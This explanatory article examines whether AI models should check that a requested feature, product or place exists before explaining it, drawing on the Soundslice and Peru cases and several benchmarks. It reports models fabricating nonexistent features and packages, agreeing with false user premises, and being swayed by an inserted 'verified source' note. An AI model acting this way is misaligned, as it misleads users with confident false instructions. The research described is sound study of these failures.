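# Should an AI model judge whether a requested capability could exist before describing how to use it?

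## Requests for things that do not exist

People sometimes ask AI chatbots how to use software features, services or places that do not exist. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude may then give fluent, detailed instructions anyway, for example for a menu that no program has. A capability request takes for granted that some feature, product, service or method exists and asks how to use it. A plausibility check is the model's judgement, before it answers, of whether the capability could exist and whether it probably does. Researchers have built such checks into question-answering systems since at least 2021, and AI companies now write instructions for their models that are relevant to the same problem.

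A well-documented case comes from Soundslice, a website that turns photographs of sheet music into notation that musicians can play back and edit. In the months before July 2025, Adrian Holovaty, one of its developers, noticed in the error logs that users were uploading screenshots of ChatGPT conversations. The screenshots contained ASCII tablature, which writes guitar music in plain text, with a row of hyphens for each string and numbers for the frets. *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (2025) recounts that the uploads puzzled Holovaty for weeks, until he tried ChatGPT himself and found it directing people to open a Soundslice account and import their tablature to hear it played.

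Soundslice had no such import function and, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It*, had never advertised one. Holovaty said, as PC Gamer reported, that users uploaded five to ten images a day for a month or two, or roughly 150 to 600 in total. That excludes anyone who looked for the function and gave up. The company considered posting disclaimers but instead built the importer, which Holovaty had ranked near the bottom of the software he expected to write that year. He was glad to help users but uneasy about the reason, asking, "Should we really be developing features in response to misinformation?" The programmer Simon Willison (2025) remarked in a blog note that building the feature was easier than persuading OpenAI to correct ChatGPT.

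The invention was a reasonable guess, because Soundslice already handled tablature. Its product page, *Notation and tab editor*, advertised native support for nearly every kind of tab marking and imports of YouTube videos and MP3 files. Only the plain-text format was missing. The false claim seems to have started in ChatGPT's answers, and users then brought it to the site. A user who then asked ChatGPT how to run the import would have been making a capability request based on ChatGPT's own invention.

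A similar invention put two tourists in Peru at physical risk. Futurism's *AI Endangering Tourists by Sending Them to Nonexistent Landmarks in Hazardous Locations*, drawing on a BBC report, describes them heading for a "Sacred Canyon of Humantay" in the Andes. A local guide, Miguel Angel Gongora Meza, overheard them and stopped them because the canyon does not exist. He warned that travellers who follow such advice can find themselves at 4,000 metres without oxygen or a phone signal. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents (2025) lists the case as *AI-Generated Travel Advice Sends Tourists to Non-Existent and Dangerous Destinations in Peru*. Futurism also mentions a couple who got stuck on a Japanese mountain after ChatGPT gave them the wrong opening time for a path. That error was different because the path was real, so checking whether it existed would not have helped them.

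### Could it exist, does it exist, is it allowed?

A capability request can go wrong on any of three questions.

A user may ask how to use a capability that physics rules out, such as a setting that lets a phone fully recharge itself from the light of its own screen.

A user may ask for something that does not currently exist, such as the stock symbol of Mars, the candy maker. Thousands of companies have stock symbols, but Mars does not because its shares do not trade publicly. In *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021) found this question in a collection of naturally occurring queries.

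Some capabilities are feasible but unlawful to offer or use. For example, a user might ask which high-street bank opens accounts for customers who refuse to identify themselves. A bank could easily offer such accounts, but most countries' laws require banks to know who their customers are.

Physical limits are the same everywhere and don't change, but whether something exists can change overnight. Mars, a private company, could list its shares, and "How do I import ASCII tab into Soundslice?" had no answer until Soundslice added the feature in the summer of 2025. Laws vary by country, and a ban doesn't show that nobody offers the thing, since people do sell things illegally.

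The Soundslice tablature importer and the Humantay canyon were both possible, but neither existed at the time. Soundslice later built the importer, which shows that a website can read plain-text tablature, and nothing about the Andes rules out another canyon. A model that checked only whether each could exist would have accepted both. A plausibility check therefore also has to cover whether the capability probably does exist, and general knowledge of how the world works helps much less with that.

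### What a question takes for granted

Linguists call the implicit assumption in such a request a presupposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) describes it as information that speakers mark as taken for granted, rather than as the main point of what they say. Certain words, including "the", carry presuppositions, which remain when a statement becomes a question. "It's the knave that stole the tarts" and "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" both presuppose that there is a knave. In the same way, "Where is the tab importer?" presupposes that there is a tab importer.

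Philosophers disagree about sentences whose presuppositions fail. Bertrand Russell held that "The King of France is bald" is false, since France has no king; P. F. Strawson replied that the sentence may be neither true nor false. The practical consequence is clearer for questions. A false-premise question, one with a false presupposition, has no direct answer, and trying to give one endorses the mistake. Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) follow an older proposal from linguistics that the right reply is to deny the presupposition. Their dataset, *CREPE*, contains about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

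The base rate, or the share of all requests that rest on a false presupposition, varies by source. Yu and colleagues put it at 25% in their Reddit data. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, hand-labelled 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and found a rate of about 13%. Neither figure measures requests for nonexistent features specifically. When Yu and colleagues sorted 50 of their false-premise questions by type, only three (6%) assumed the existence of something that did not exist. Most of the others reflected a misunderstanding of how something real works, such as a question about how power plants store current. The base rate for capability requests could be well below 13% in general chat, or well above it on a software company's help page.

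### How models answer, and how they go wrong

A language model answers from statistical patterns it learned from a very large body of text. It has no list of existing products to check. Its answer draws on freshly fetched documents only if the system includes a search tool and the model uses it.

Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define hallucination as fluent, grammatical content that is factually inaccurate or lacks support in outside evidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, stress that these falsehoods are plausible and overconfident. They asked one model three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. They also distinguish hallucinations that contradict the user's prompt from those that contradict the training data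 or the outside world. Instructions for a nonexistent feature contradict the outside world, but nothing in the user's message exposes the error. If anything, the message supports it by treating the feature as real.

A model can abstain instead of inventing an answer. In their survey *Know Your Limits* (2024), Wen, Yao and colleagues define abstention as the refusal to answer a query, and they include behaviours ranging from saying "I don't know" to refuting the query outright. By this definition, "Soundslice has no such feature" is an abstention, though it is more useful than silence. The survey also describes partial abstention, in which a model both declines and answers. With capability requests, this takes the form of hedged compliance, in which the model warns that the feature may not exist and then explains how to use it. The warning is easy to miss, and the user is still left with steps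 that don't work.

Whether a model abstains at the right moments depends partly on its calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model makes claims with 80% confidence, 80% of them are true. Wen and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to estimate the model's confidence in its response and have it abstain when the estimate falls below a threshold. They caution that confidence in a response is a poor guide to whether the question has an answer.

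Even a well-calibrated model has little information about recent events. Its training data contain nothing from after its knowledge cutoff, but in practice that date is not sharp, so Anthropic publishes a "reliable" cutoff, the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a reference page for the model it released that September, gives June 2026 for Fable 5.1 and February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model on sale at the same time. Soundslice's importer appeared between those dates, so without a search, a model with the earlier cutoff would have little information about it and might well deny that it exists.

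That denial would be a wrongful objection, because the model disputes a capability that does exist. In a missed objection, the model describes how to use a capability that does not exist. A model that objects more readily will miss fewer of these but make more wrongful objections. To catch both errors, a tester can pair each request for a missing capability with a matched control, a slightly edited version that the product can satisfy. Before the importer existed, a control for "How do I import ASCII tab into Soundslice?" might have been "How do I import a YouTube video into Soundslice?" If a model had objected to both, its objection to the first would not have been evidence that it could recognize a missing capability, since it might simply object often.

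A model could also be right that Soundslice's importer exists and still lead a guitarist to expect far too much from it. According to Soundslice's help page, the importer makes every note a quarter note, always uses 4/4 time and the key of C major, and ignores bends.

### The steps of a plausibility check

Kim and colleagues laid out a three-step procedure: write out what the question presupposes, try to verify it against a source, and explain the result to the user. Wang and colleagues describe much the same sequence as the typical approach in 2026. For capability requests, it helps to divide the work further, because judging an assumption from memory takes less work than looking it up and goes wrong for different reasons, and a model that finds a false assumption must still decide what to do about it. The Mars question can serve as the example.

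1. Notice the assumption. "What is the stock symbol for Mars candy?" takes for granted that Mars has a stock symbol.
2. Judge it. From what it learned in training, the model estimates whether the thing could exist and probably does. Large food companies often have stock symbols, so the assumption looks likely unless the model also recalls that Mars is privately owned.
3. Look it up. A search of exchange listings or the company's own site can settle what memory leaves open. Finding nothing is weaker evidence, because few documents bother to state that something does not exist.
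4. Decide whether to object. The decision turns on how sure the model is by now, and on what a wrongful objection would cost compared with a missed one.
5. Word the answer. Kim and colleagues suggest "There is no stock symbol for Mars candy" in place of a bare "unanswerable", and the reason, that the company is not publicly traded, fits in the same sentence.

Each step can fail separately, even the seemingly trivial one of listing a question's presuppositions. Kim and colleagues wrote a program that derived presuppositions from a question's grammar. One of them examined 162 of its outputs and found 134 valid. One invalid output, derived from "Bachelor's degree", was that somebody or something called Bachelor has a degree. Current language models do not depend on hand-written rules like these, but a question can still carry several presuppositions, and the check depends on listing them correctly.

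People who accept this description of the steps still disagree about whether a model should carry them out. One view, reflected in Kim and colleagues' design, is that the model should check first and name any false assumption it finds. Another is that it should assume the thing exists, because most people ask about things that do. Wang and colleagues' results lend this some support, since plain answering scored best once they weighted for a 13% base rate. A third view is that the model should look up whether the thing exists instead of relying on its own judgement.

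Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reproduces the instructions that the company places ahead of conversations in its apps. These tend to favour looking things up. Under them, Claude should neither confirm nor deny claims about events after June 2026 that it cannot verify without a search, and should direct the user to web search when its knowledge may be out of date. The instructions are stricter about Anthropic's own products. If someone asks how to do something in the Claude app, Claude should say that it does not know and point to the company's support site.

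## Why models describe things that do not exist

A listener who answers "Where is the tab importer?" by describing a Soundslice menu has accepted without discussion that the importer exists. Philosophers of language call this accommodation. People do it routinely, and it is a plausible first explanation of why chatbots write instructions for features that don't exist. The competing explanation is that the model has too little information about the product to tell real features from invented ones. The two problems need different remedies, so it matters how much of the failure each accounts for.

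### How an assumption enters a conversation

The philosopher David Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, compared conversation to baseball. Both have a running score that determines which moves are correct, and in conversation the score includes whatever the participants currently take for granted. A batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the rules, and his walking does not change the count to four. But when a speaker says something that requires a missing assumption, the participants usually start taking that assumption for granted at once, which makes the remark acceptable. That is why it sounds odd to say "All Fred's children are asleep, and Fred has children." The listener has already assumed from the first half that Fred has children, so the second half adds nothing.

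Lewis says the assumption takes effect "provided that nobody objects", so a listener can block it by replying "But France has three kings!" but lets it in by saying nothing. The rule governs only what the conversation takes for granted. A babysitter's mention of Fred's children does not make him a father, and a guitarist's question about where to find a menu in Soundslice did not create the menu. Stalnaker, in *Common Ground*, allows for this difference between what people assume and what is true. He describes presupposing as taking something for granted, or at least acting as if one does, as background shared by the people talking.

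Accommodating a speaker's assumptions usually serves people well. Someone who says "my sister's train is late" knows better than the listener whether she has a sister, and asking her for proof would be tiresome. Epistemic vigilance keeps people from believing everything they hear. Wu, Liu and Oktar (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, describe it as the capacity to track the processes that produce what other people communicate. A capability request calls for more vigilance than the remark about the train. The person asking how to use a feature often knows less about the product than the listener, who therefore has little reason to defer.

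If a model describes nonexistent features mainly because it accepts what a question assumes, it should do well on "Does Soundslice have a tab importer?" and badly on "How do I use the tab importer?", because only the second question assumes the importer exists. If the main cause is a lack of information, it should do about equally badly on both.

### Testing models with invented names

That comparison requires things that almost certainly do not exist, and the simplest way to get them is to make up names. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models this way in *HalluLens*. They made 8,000 names by swapping words between real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, creating creatures such as "Penapis lusitanica", and checked the results against databases of real names. They also had language models brainstorm 1,950 businesses, events and product brands, such as a Hong Kong bookstore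 called Storyhouse, and used a web search to confirm that none existed. They then asked for information about each name and counted how often a model replied as if the thing existed.

GPT-4o described 66% of the recombined names and 19% of the brainstormed ones as if they referred to real things. All 13 models did worse on the recombined names. Familiarity may be part of the reason, since the parts of a recombined name probably appeared in the models' training data. But the two sets also cover different subjects, with species and drugs in the recombined set and shops, events and brands in the brainstormed one. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones have long replaced them.

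*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) is a larger study, with 62,411 invented names and 23 models. About 37,000 of the names are technical terms from medicine, science and law. A program makes each term by cutting real words at common prefixes and suffixes, joining the pieces into new words, and then replacing half the words of a real term with words from a pool of the real and new words. For example, "enteric" and "macromolecule" yield "entermolecule", which turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". The other 25,510 are names of events, creative works and places. The program makes these by finding phrases that recur across many real names, such as "Battle for", and attaching a rarer word or phrase from the same category, as in "Battle for Wagner".

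The program then searched for each name in Dolma, a corpus of 3.4 billion documents assembled for training language models, trying four styles of capitalisation. It rejected any name with even one exact match, which removed 28% of the 109,573 candidates. Thinning out overused patterns among the rest produced the final set.

A name missing from Dolma could still be real, particularly since the corpus stops in 2023. Jung and Gonen therefore ran a separate web-search check on 2,260 of the names. It flagged 4.6% as real, and removing those barely changed the results. A harder problem is that some invented names still have a plausible meaning. For example, a doctor could reasonably explain "levamisole dermatitis" as a skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole. The scoring can penalize a model for giving such an explanation, because it counts any information about an invented name as a hallucination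 unless the model expresses enough doubt or points out the problem with the name.

### Whether it exists, and what it is

Jung and Gonen asked the models existence questions, such as "Is 'X' a real term?" They also asked what X means, when it first emerged, where it started, and about its etymology, uses, and relation to other concepts. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decided whether the model had abstained in each response. On a sample of 120 responses, the judge agreed with human annotators at least as well as they agreed with one another.

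The table gives the percentage of responses that treated an invented term as real, for some of the models, on a subset of 1,060 terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it emerge? | Where did it start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 | 41.6 | 14.1 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8 | 37.0 | 7.0 | 19.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 72.7 |
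| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.2 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |

Gemini 3.6 Flash confirmed the existence of 6.3% of the invented terms and explained the meaning of 41.6%. The gap was much wider for GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, which rarely said that a term was real but gave an origin for 73% of them. On terms and names together, Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than the older Gemini 3.5 Flash on seven of the eight combinations of question and name type. The six open models that ran on the full set of names averaged 16.2% on existence questions and 33.4% on meaning questions.

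The results so far fit what accommodation predicts, but the other columns fit less neatly. "Where did X start?" presupposes that X exists at least as strongly as "What does X mean?", yet Gemini 3.6 Flash made fewer errors on place than on meaning, and fewer still on dates. Llama 3.1 8B almost never invented a date for a term, although it confirmed that one term in seven was real. Jung and Gonen suggest that how tightly the question constrains the answer also matters. A model can improvise a meaning from the parts of a word, but a date has to be specific. Questions about a term's uses and advantages also drew more inventions than questions about dates and places. They are the closest in the benchmark to a capability request such as "How do I use X?", which leaves a lot of room for a plausible answer.

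### Model size, reasoning and plausible names

Larger models were not reliably better. In the Qwen 3 family, the rate on questions about what terms mean fell from 23% for the smallest model (1.7 billion parameters) to 8% at 14 billion, then rose to 14% at 32 billion. Meta's Llama looks worse, with a rate of 26% at 8 billion parameters and 51% at 70 billion.

The Llama comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the smaller model is from release 3.1 and the larger one is from release 3.3. Bang and colleagues tested both releases at 70 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 accepted 24% of their invented names on average, and Llama 3.3 accepted 41%. They also asked 5,000 questions answerable from Wikipedia. Llama 3.1 70B wrongly declined 52% of those, Llama 3.3 70B declined 20%, and the small Llama 3.1 8B declined 83%. The two releases therefore differed greatly in how readily they answered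 questions, even at the same size. The small model's good record on invented names looks less impressive because it also declined most of the answerable questions. Jung and Gonen likewise found that the models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on well-known real ones.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which should give them a chance to notice a false assumption. Jung and Gonen report that these models hallucinated more than others, in line with AbstentionBench, a broader test of whether models decline unanswerable questions. Their own evidence for this is fairly thin, because they do not report running any model both with and without reasoning, and Gemma 3 12B, which does not reason in this way, did worse than the reasoning models on nearly every question type. More reasoning seemed to help GPT-OSS 20B. Raising its reasoning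 setting from low to medium cut invented places of origin from 73% to 44%. But at the medium setting the model ran out of space before finishing about three quarters of its answers to those questions, and the 44% covers only the answers it finished.

Models hallucinated more often when a made-up name looked natural, as measured by how predictable it was to a language model and how closely it resembled the real name it came from. The correlations were weak, at about 0.2, but they had the same sign in all seven open models that Jung and Gonen examined. This is a problem for capability requests because users tend to ask for features that would make sense, and the features they guess at will often have natural names.

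Jung and Gonen compared how models respond to invented names, rare real names (which appear at most 15 times in Dolma) and common real names (which appear at least 500 times). Across 64 combinations of model, question and name type, abstention on invented names correlated much more strongly with abstention on rare names (0.78) than with abstention on common names (0.31). When models did abstain, they also used similar wording for invented and rare names.

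They present this as a practical advantage, since testers can use invented names to study how models handle rare ones. But it is a problem for a plausibility check, because it suggests that models respond largely to how unfamiliar a name is and much less to whether the thing exists. A model that learned to flag every unfamiliar name would also flag a real feature that a small company launched last month.

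### When the user insists

Most false assumptions concern real things that people have misunderstood. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, collected about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, each with a label of true, false or mixed, and wrote every claim into five queries of increasing insistence. For the false claim that garlic cures flu, the series might run as follows:

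- Neutral: "Does garlic cure flu?"
- Mild: "I've heard garlic may cure flu. Is that right?"
- Unequivocal: "Which studies show that garlic cures flu?"
- Writing request: "Write an article on how garlic cures flu."
- Writing demand: "I need a report proving that garlic cures flu, with citations."

Unlike the tests with invented names, this one ran the same models with reasoning on and with it off or at a minimum. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by roughly 2 to 11 percentage points. With reasoning on, the models still failed to challenge between 26% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 42% (GPT-OSS 20B) of false claims, averaged over the five levels, and between 37% and 70% at the most insistent level. Reasoning also made some models agree with fewer true claims. With it on, Qwen 3 8B correctly disagreed with 67% of false claims instead of 55%, but agreed with only 70% of true ones instead of 77%. Part of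 its improvement may therefore come from objecting more readily to any claim.

The claim stays the same while the wording changes, so missing knowledge cannot explain a rise in agreement from one level to the next. The two writing levels measure instruction-following as well as accommodation, because a model asked for an article in favour of a claim may comply as it would when helping a student prepare one side of a debate. The mild and unequivocal levels are closer to an ordinary capability request, in which the user has a wrong idea and wants help.

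Sathyanathan and colleagues also read the reasoning behind 240 answers in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B supported a false claim. The model expressed uncertainty in 57% of them. Usually it then made small factual errors while gathering support for the claim, and later steps built on those errors until the conclusion sounded confident. In 43% of the cases, the reasoning left out contrary evidence, picked favourable facts or misstated them. About 12% involved fabrication, nearly all of it at the two writing levels.

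Some researchers think that a model infers what the user believes from a presupposition in the question and treats agreement as the outcome the user wants, a tendency called sycophancy. They suggest that training for reasoning may make this worse, because it rewards arriving at a single confident answer, and a factual question gives fewer signs than a mathematical one that an earlier step went wrong. They did not test this explanation. *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts*, from Mass General Brigham, presents a similar view and reports that models such as GPT-4 complied with illogical medical requests although they had the information to challenge them.

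Models also defer to text that does not come from the user, so pleasing the user can't be the whole explanation. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) took trivia questions that models had answered correctly and added a note saying that a verified source gave a different, wrong answer. The note overturned between 45% and 88% of the correct answers in seven of eight models. In most of the models, it overturned more answers than the same wrong answer did when it came from a user who claimed to be an expert. The two kinds of deference are partly separate inside three of the models, because Kumar and Chopra could suppress one and leave much of the other in place. A model trained to stop flattering its users might therefore still repeat a false claim from a web page.

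### A signal of familiarity inside the model

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which can carry information that never appears in the answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched these activations for signs that a model recognizes a name. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

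One feature was active almost only on known names, such as LeBron James, and another almost only on unknown names, such as Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player. The unknown-name feature was also active on made-up titles that resemble real ones, including the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

Ferrando and colleagues changed the features directly to test whether they affect what a model does. They replaced the model's internal state x with x + αd, where d is the direction that corresponds to a feature and α sets the strength of the push. A push towards "unknown" made the smaller Gemma 2 model decline almost every question, including, in one example, a question about a famous basketball player. A push towards "known" led it to invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The unknown-name feature seems to work partly by reducing how much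 later parts of the model attend to the name, which makes facts about the name harder to retrieve.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in Gemma 2 before it had any chat training, but the same features also controlled refusals in the chat version. They infer that chat training put an existing recognition mechanism to a new use. The model's answers do not always reflect this mechanism, though. When they asked the smaller Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew a name, yes or no, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. A direct question therefore does not guarantee a reliable answer, at least from a small model that has to reply in one word.

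Recognizing a name can also lead a model to give a wrong answer. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) cites 2025 work that traced how features inside a model switch one another on and off, and that found "known answer" features that produce hallucinations when they misfire. By default, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku treated a question as one it could not answer, but features for familiar names suppressed that default. In one case the model recognized a researcher's name, which apparently lifted the default, and it then credited that researcher with a real paper that other people had written.

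Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, measured the signal more finely by recording activations from 12 models at the last word of a question, before any answer began. The questions covered 1,200 real Polish people and places, from obscure to famous, and 240 invented ones. In every model family, a simple classifier trained on the activations could separate real from invented names. In models with extra training on Polish text, the classifier's score also rose with the name's popularity, as measured by Wikipedia page views, but it hardly did in the other models.

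Only one of the 12 models, Gemma 4 12B, ever declined to answer. Brzezinka could change its refusal rate by steering it along the familiarity direction, raising the rate from 24% to 100% on well-known names and lowering it from 73% to zero on unknown ones. Qwen 3 14B had a similar signal, but the signal had no visible effect on its answers, and it confidently made things up about obscure Polish people and places. Yet the same model was among the best on Jung and Gonen's invented terms, giving a meaning for only 8% of them. The comparison is loose because the two tests differ in language and subject matter, and the Polish prompt demanded a one-sentence answer. Still, it suggests that whether a model acts on unfamiliarity depends a good deal on how someone asks the question.

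A familiarity signal has limits even when a model uses it. The earlier study of Bielik, a family of Polish models, compared famous, obscure and invented names. According to Brzezinka, it found that activations separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly but were much less useful for predicting whether the model's answer would be correct. A model can recognize a name and still get a fact about it wrong, as the case of the misattributed paper also showed.

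### Recognizing a flaw and answering anyway

Mathematics problems can test this without unfamiliar names. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models unsolvable problems, for instance ones missing a key quantity. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if they judged a problem unsolvable. In the main comparison, they gave that reply for 17% to 54% of the problems. Otherwise they supplied the missing quantity themselves or repeated their reasoning until they ran out of space, sometimes after writing that the problem lacked information.

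Liu and colleagues looked for signs that the models had detected the flaw. They trained classifiers on the models' activations during reasoning, and by the end most of the classifiers could tell solvable from unsolvable problems with more than 80% accuracy. They also interrupted the reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had reasoned in circles, it correctly answered "I don't know" when interrupted at some point.

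When asked to explain why the problem was unanswerable, the models often gave a correct reason. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the wording of the request implies that the problem has no answer, and a model that simply accepted this premise would start looking for a flaw. The classifiers don't have this weakness, but they show only that the information was present, not that the model could have used it.

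The models' confidence in "I don't know" was lower in the failed cases than in the successful ones. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that the recognition was there but too weak to stop the model from answering. When they monitored the activations and prompted the model to abstain at the right moment, the strongest model's abstention rate rose from 54% to 78%, and its accuracy on solvable problems fell by less than two points. The better-timed prompt prevented about half of the failures without giving the model any new facts.

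### How much is missing knowledge

Jung and Gonen's figures give a rough estimate of how often Gemini 3.6 Flash describes things whose existence it would not confirm. Of the 1,060 invented terms in the table, it defined 441 and confirmed the existence of 67. Even if it defined all 67, that leaves at least 374 terms, or 85% of those it defined, whose existence it would not confirm when asked directly. The same calculation gives 77% for questions about place and 55% for questions about dates. For Gemma 3 12B, a much weaker model, the figure for meanings is 62%.

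A model's refusal to confirm a term may reflect only unfamiliarity, rather than knowledge that the term does not exist, and models often treat rare real terms in much the same way. Some of the definitions were probably also reasonable readings of the words. Still, not recognizing a term is a good reason to say so, or to search for it, before explaining what it means. At least in these two models, more than half of the failure on invented names therefore seems to come from not acting on information the model had.

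Missing knowledge probably plays a larger part in requests for product features. "Entermolecule chemistry" looks strange, whereas a tab importer for Soundslice combines a real product with a function that other programs have. If other models work like Claude 3.5 Haiku, recognizing the product's name could suppress the reluctance that would have kept the model from inventing a feature. The "Turquoise Submarine" case suggests that models may also be able to detect an unfamiliar combination of familiar words, but none of these experiments tested this with software features.

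Having a model check whether something exists before explaining how to use it should therefore catch many invented terms. The check would help less with a Soundslice importer, because it would rely on the same limited information about what the product can do.

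## Judging by technical limits

Some requested capabilities are mathematically or physically impossible. A model that has little information about Soundslice can still identify these from general knowledge of mathematics and physics, so they ought to be the easy cases for a plausibility check.

### What can never exist and what does not exist now

Suppose a developer asks for a compressor that makes every file smaller and can always restore the original exactly. This is impossible because there are 2^n files of exactly n bits but only 2^n − 1 shorter files. For three bits, that means eight originals and seven shorter files, counting the empty one. At least two originals would have to share a compressed version, so the program could not restore both correctly. No future computer or programming language will change the count. Real compressors work because they shrink the kinds of files people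 actually have and make some others slightly longer.

Now suppose the developer asks a model to add the crate serde_ultra and use it to convert data to JSON, a common text format. Crates are packages of reusable code for the programming language Rust, which developers publish on a public registry, crates.io. A real crate, serde, does this job. Nobody has published a crate named serde_ultra, although somebody could at any time.

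Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) use both examples in *Refusing the Impossible*. They call a hallucination absolute if it contradicts something that is true in every language, on every platform and at all times, as the compressor does. They call it relative if it is false now but could become true, as with serde_ultra.

Physical laws set absolute limits too. A server in London cannot answer a user in Sydney within 50 milliseconds, because light needs about 110 milliseconds to travel there and back. The developer can still get fast answers by putting a copy of the server in Australia, so a model that only answered "impossible" would be correct but not very helpful.

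### A test with unsatisfiable requests

Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 programming requests by hand, each with a one-sentence note on why nobody can satisfy it. One group covers theoretical impossibilities, such as counting exactly how many different items are in a data stream using a fixed amount of memory. A second covers plausible packages, language features and settings that do not exist. The rest are mostly misspelled package names, libraries from the wrong programming language, and textbook problems with a twist that makes the textbook answer wrong.

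They also wrote 91 matched controls. One impossible request, for example, is for a program that guarantees agreement among computers on a network with unlimited delays, even if one computer crashes. A theorem shows that no deterministic method is certain to finish under those conditions. In the matched control, delays are usually limited and the program can use timeouts, which is how real systems reach agreement.

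Seventeen open-weight models, which anyone can download, each answered all 361 requests once. They ranged from 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the answers using the notes, and it agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138. Answers that hedged but still complied with the request counted as hallucinations.

The models hallucinated on 54% of the unsatisfiable requests and refused 31%. They gave a sound answer to the remaining 15%, for instance by correcting a misspelled name. The best model, MiniMax-M3, hallucinated on 23% and the worst, CodeLlama 7B, on 90%. The models almost never refused a control request, so they had plenty of room to refuse more often.

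The table gives the percentage of answers that were hallucinations, by model size.

| Parameters | Models | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible nonexistent software | npm packages and Rust crates only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion or fewer | 4 | 84 | 88 | 100 |
| 14 to 32 billion | 8 | 49 | 71 | 90 |
| 80 billion or more | 5 | 32 | 61 | 85 |

The last column is a subset of the one before it. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, hallucinated on all 22 requests for nonexistent Rust crates and packages on npm, the public registry for JavaScript.

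The rows differ in more than model size. The four smallest models date from 2023 and 2024, the five largest from 2025 and 2026, and Dasu and colleagues ran every model up to 32 billion parameters at reduced numerical precision. Comparisons within a model family are cleaner, but their results are mixed. Qwen2.5-Coder hallucinated on 69% of all unsatisfiable requests at 7 billion parameters and 37% at 32 billion, while OpenAI's gpt-oss hallucinated on 46% at both of its sizes. The larger gpt-oss did slightly better on theoretical impossibilities, at 26% against 30%, but no better on nonexistent software. Some of the fall from 84% to 32% therefore probably reflects newer training rather than size. The gap between the two kinds of request is harder to attribute to differences between models, because the same models answered both.

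The actual gap may be even larger. Dasu and colleagues classify named fictional algorithms, such as "Zeta-Gradient BFS", as theoretically impossible. Nobody has described an algorithm by that name but, as with serde_ultra, no theorem rules it out.

The study leaves out closed frontier models such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, so its percentages are not estimates for them.

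### Why missing names are harder

The most likely reason for the gap is that people write far more about impossible programs than about nonexistent packages. Textbooks, lecture notes and forum threads often explain why certain programs cannot exist, and a larger model retains more of that material. Hardly anyone writes that serde_ultra does not exist, so a model has to infer this from never having seen the name. That is weak evidence, because most real packages are obscure too. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) counts about 4.2 million names on npm and 857,000 on PyPI, the registry for Python. Jung and Gonen's finding that models treat rare real names much like invented ones also supports this explanation.

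Dasu and colleagues' results for misspelled names fit this explanation, though they did not test it directly. The models caught 86% of misspelled package names but described 94% of correctly spelled fictional npm packages as if they were real. A misspelling of a popular package closely resembles a name that appears many times in the training data, so the model has something to compare it with, which it lacks for a well-formed fictional name.

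MiniMax-M3 was the one model that did much better on nonexistent software, with a hallucination rate of 31%, though it still invented half of the npm packages and Rust crates. It also reasoned at such length that on 28 of the 361 requests, eight of them solvable controls, it used its whole output allowance without answering. When Dasu and colleagues gave it eight times the allowance, it finished 23 of the 28. Reasoning alone does not seem to prevent hallucination. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, a reasoning model, hallucinated on 68% of the unsatisfiable requests, compared with 37% for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which is the same size and does not reason before it answers.

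### Requests that sound routine

In one request, a developer on a deadline needed the npm package dotenv-vault-lite to load environment variables, the settings a program reads when it runs. The package did not exist, though its name builds on dotenv, a real and popular package. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an install command, sample code, a list of options and a TypeScript version, then advised never putting .env files under version control. That advice is good, which makes the rest of the answer look more trustworthy. Sixteen of the 17 models treated the package as real.

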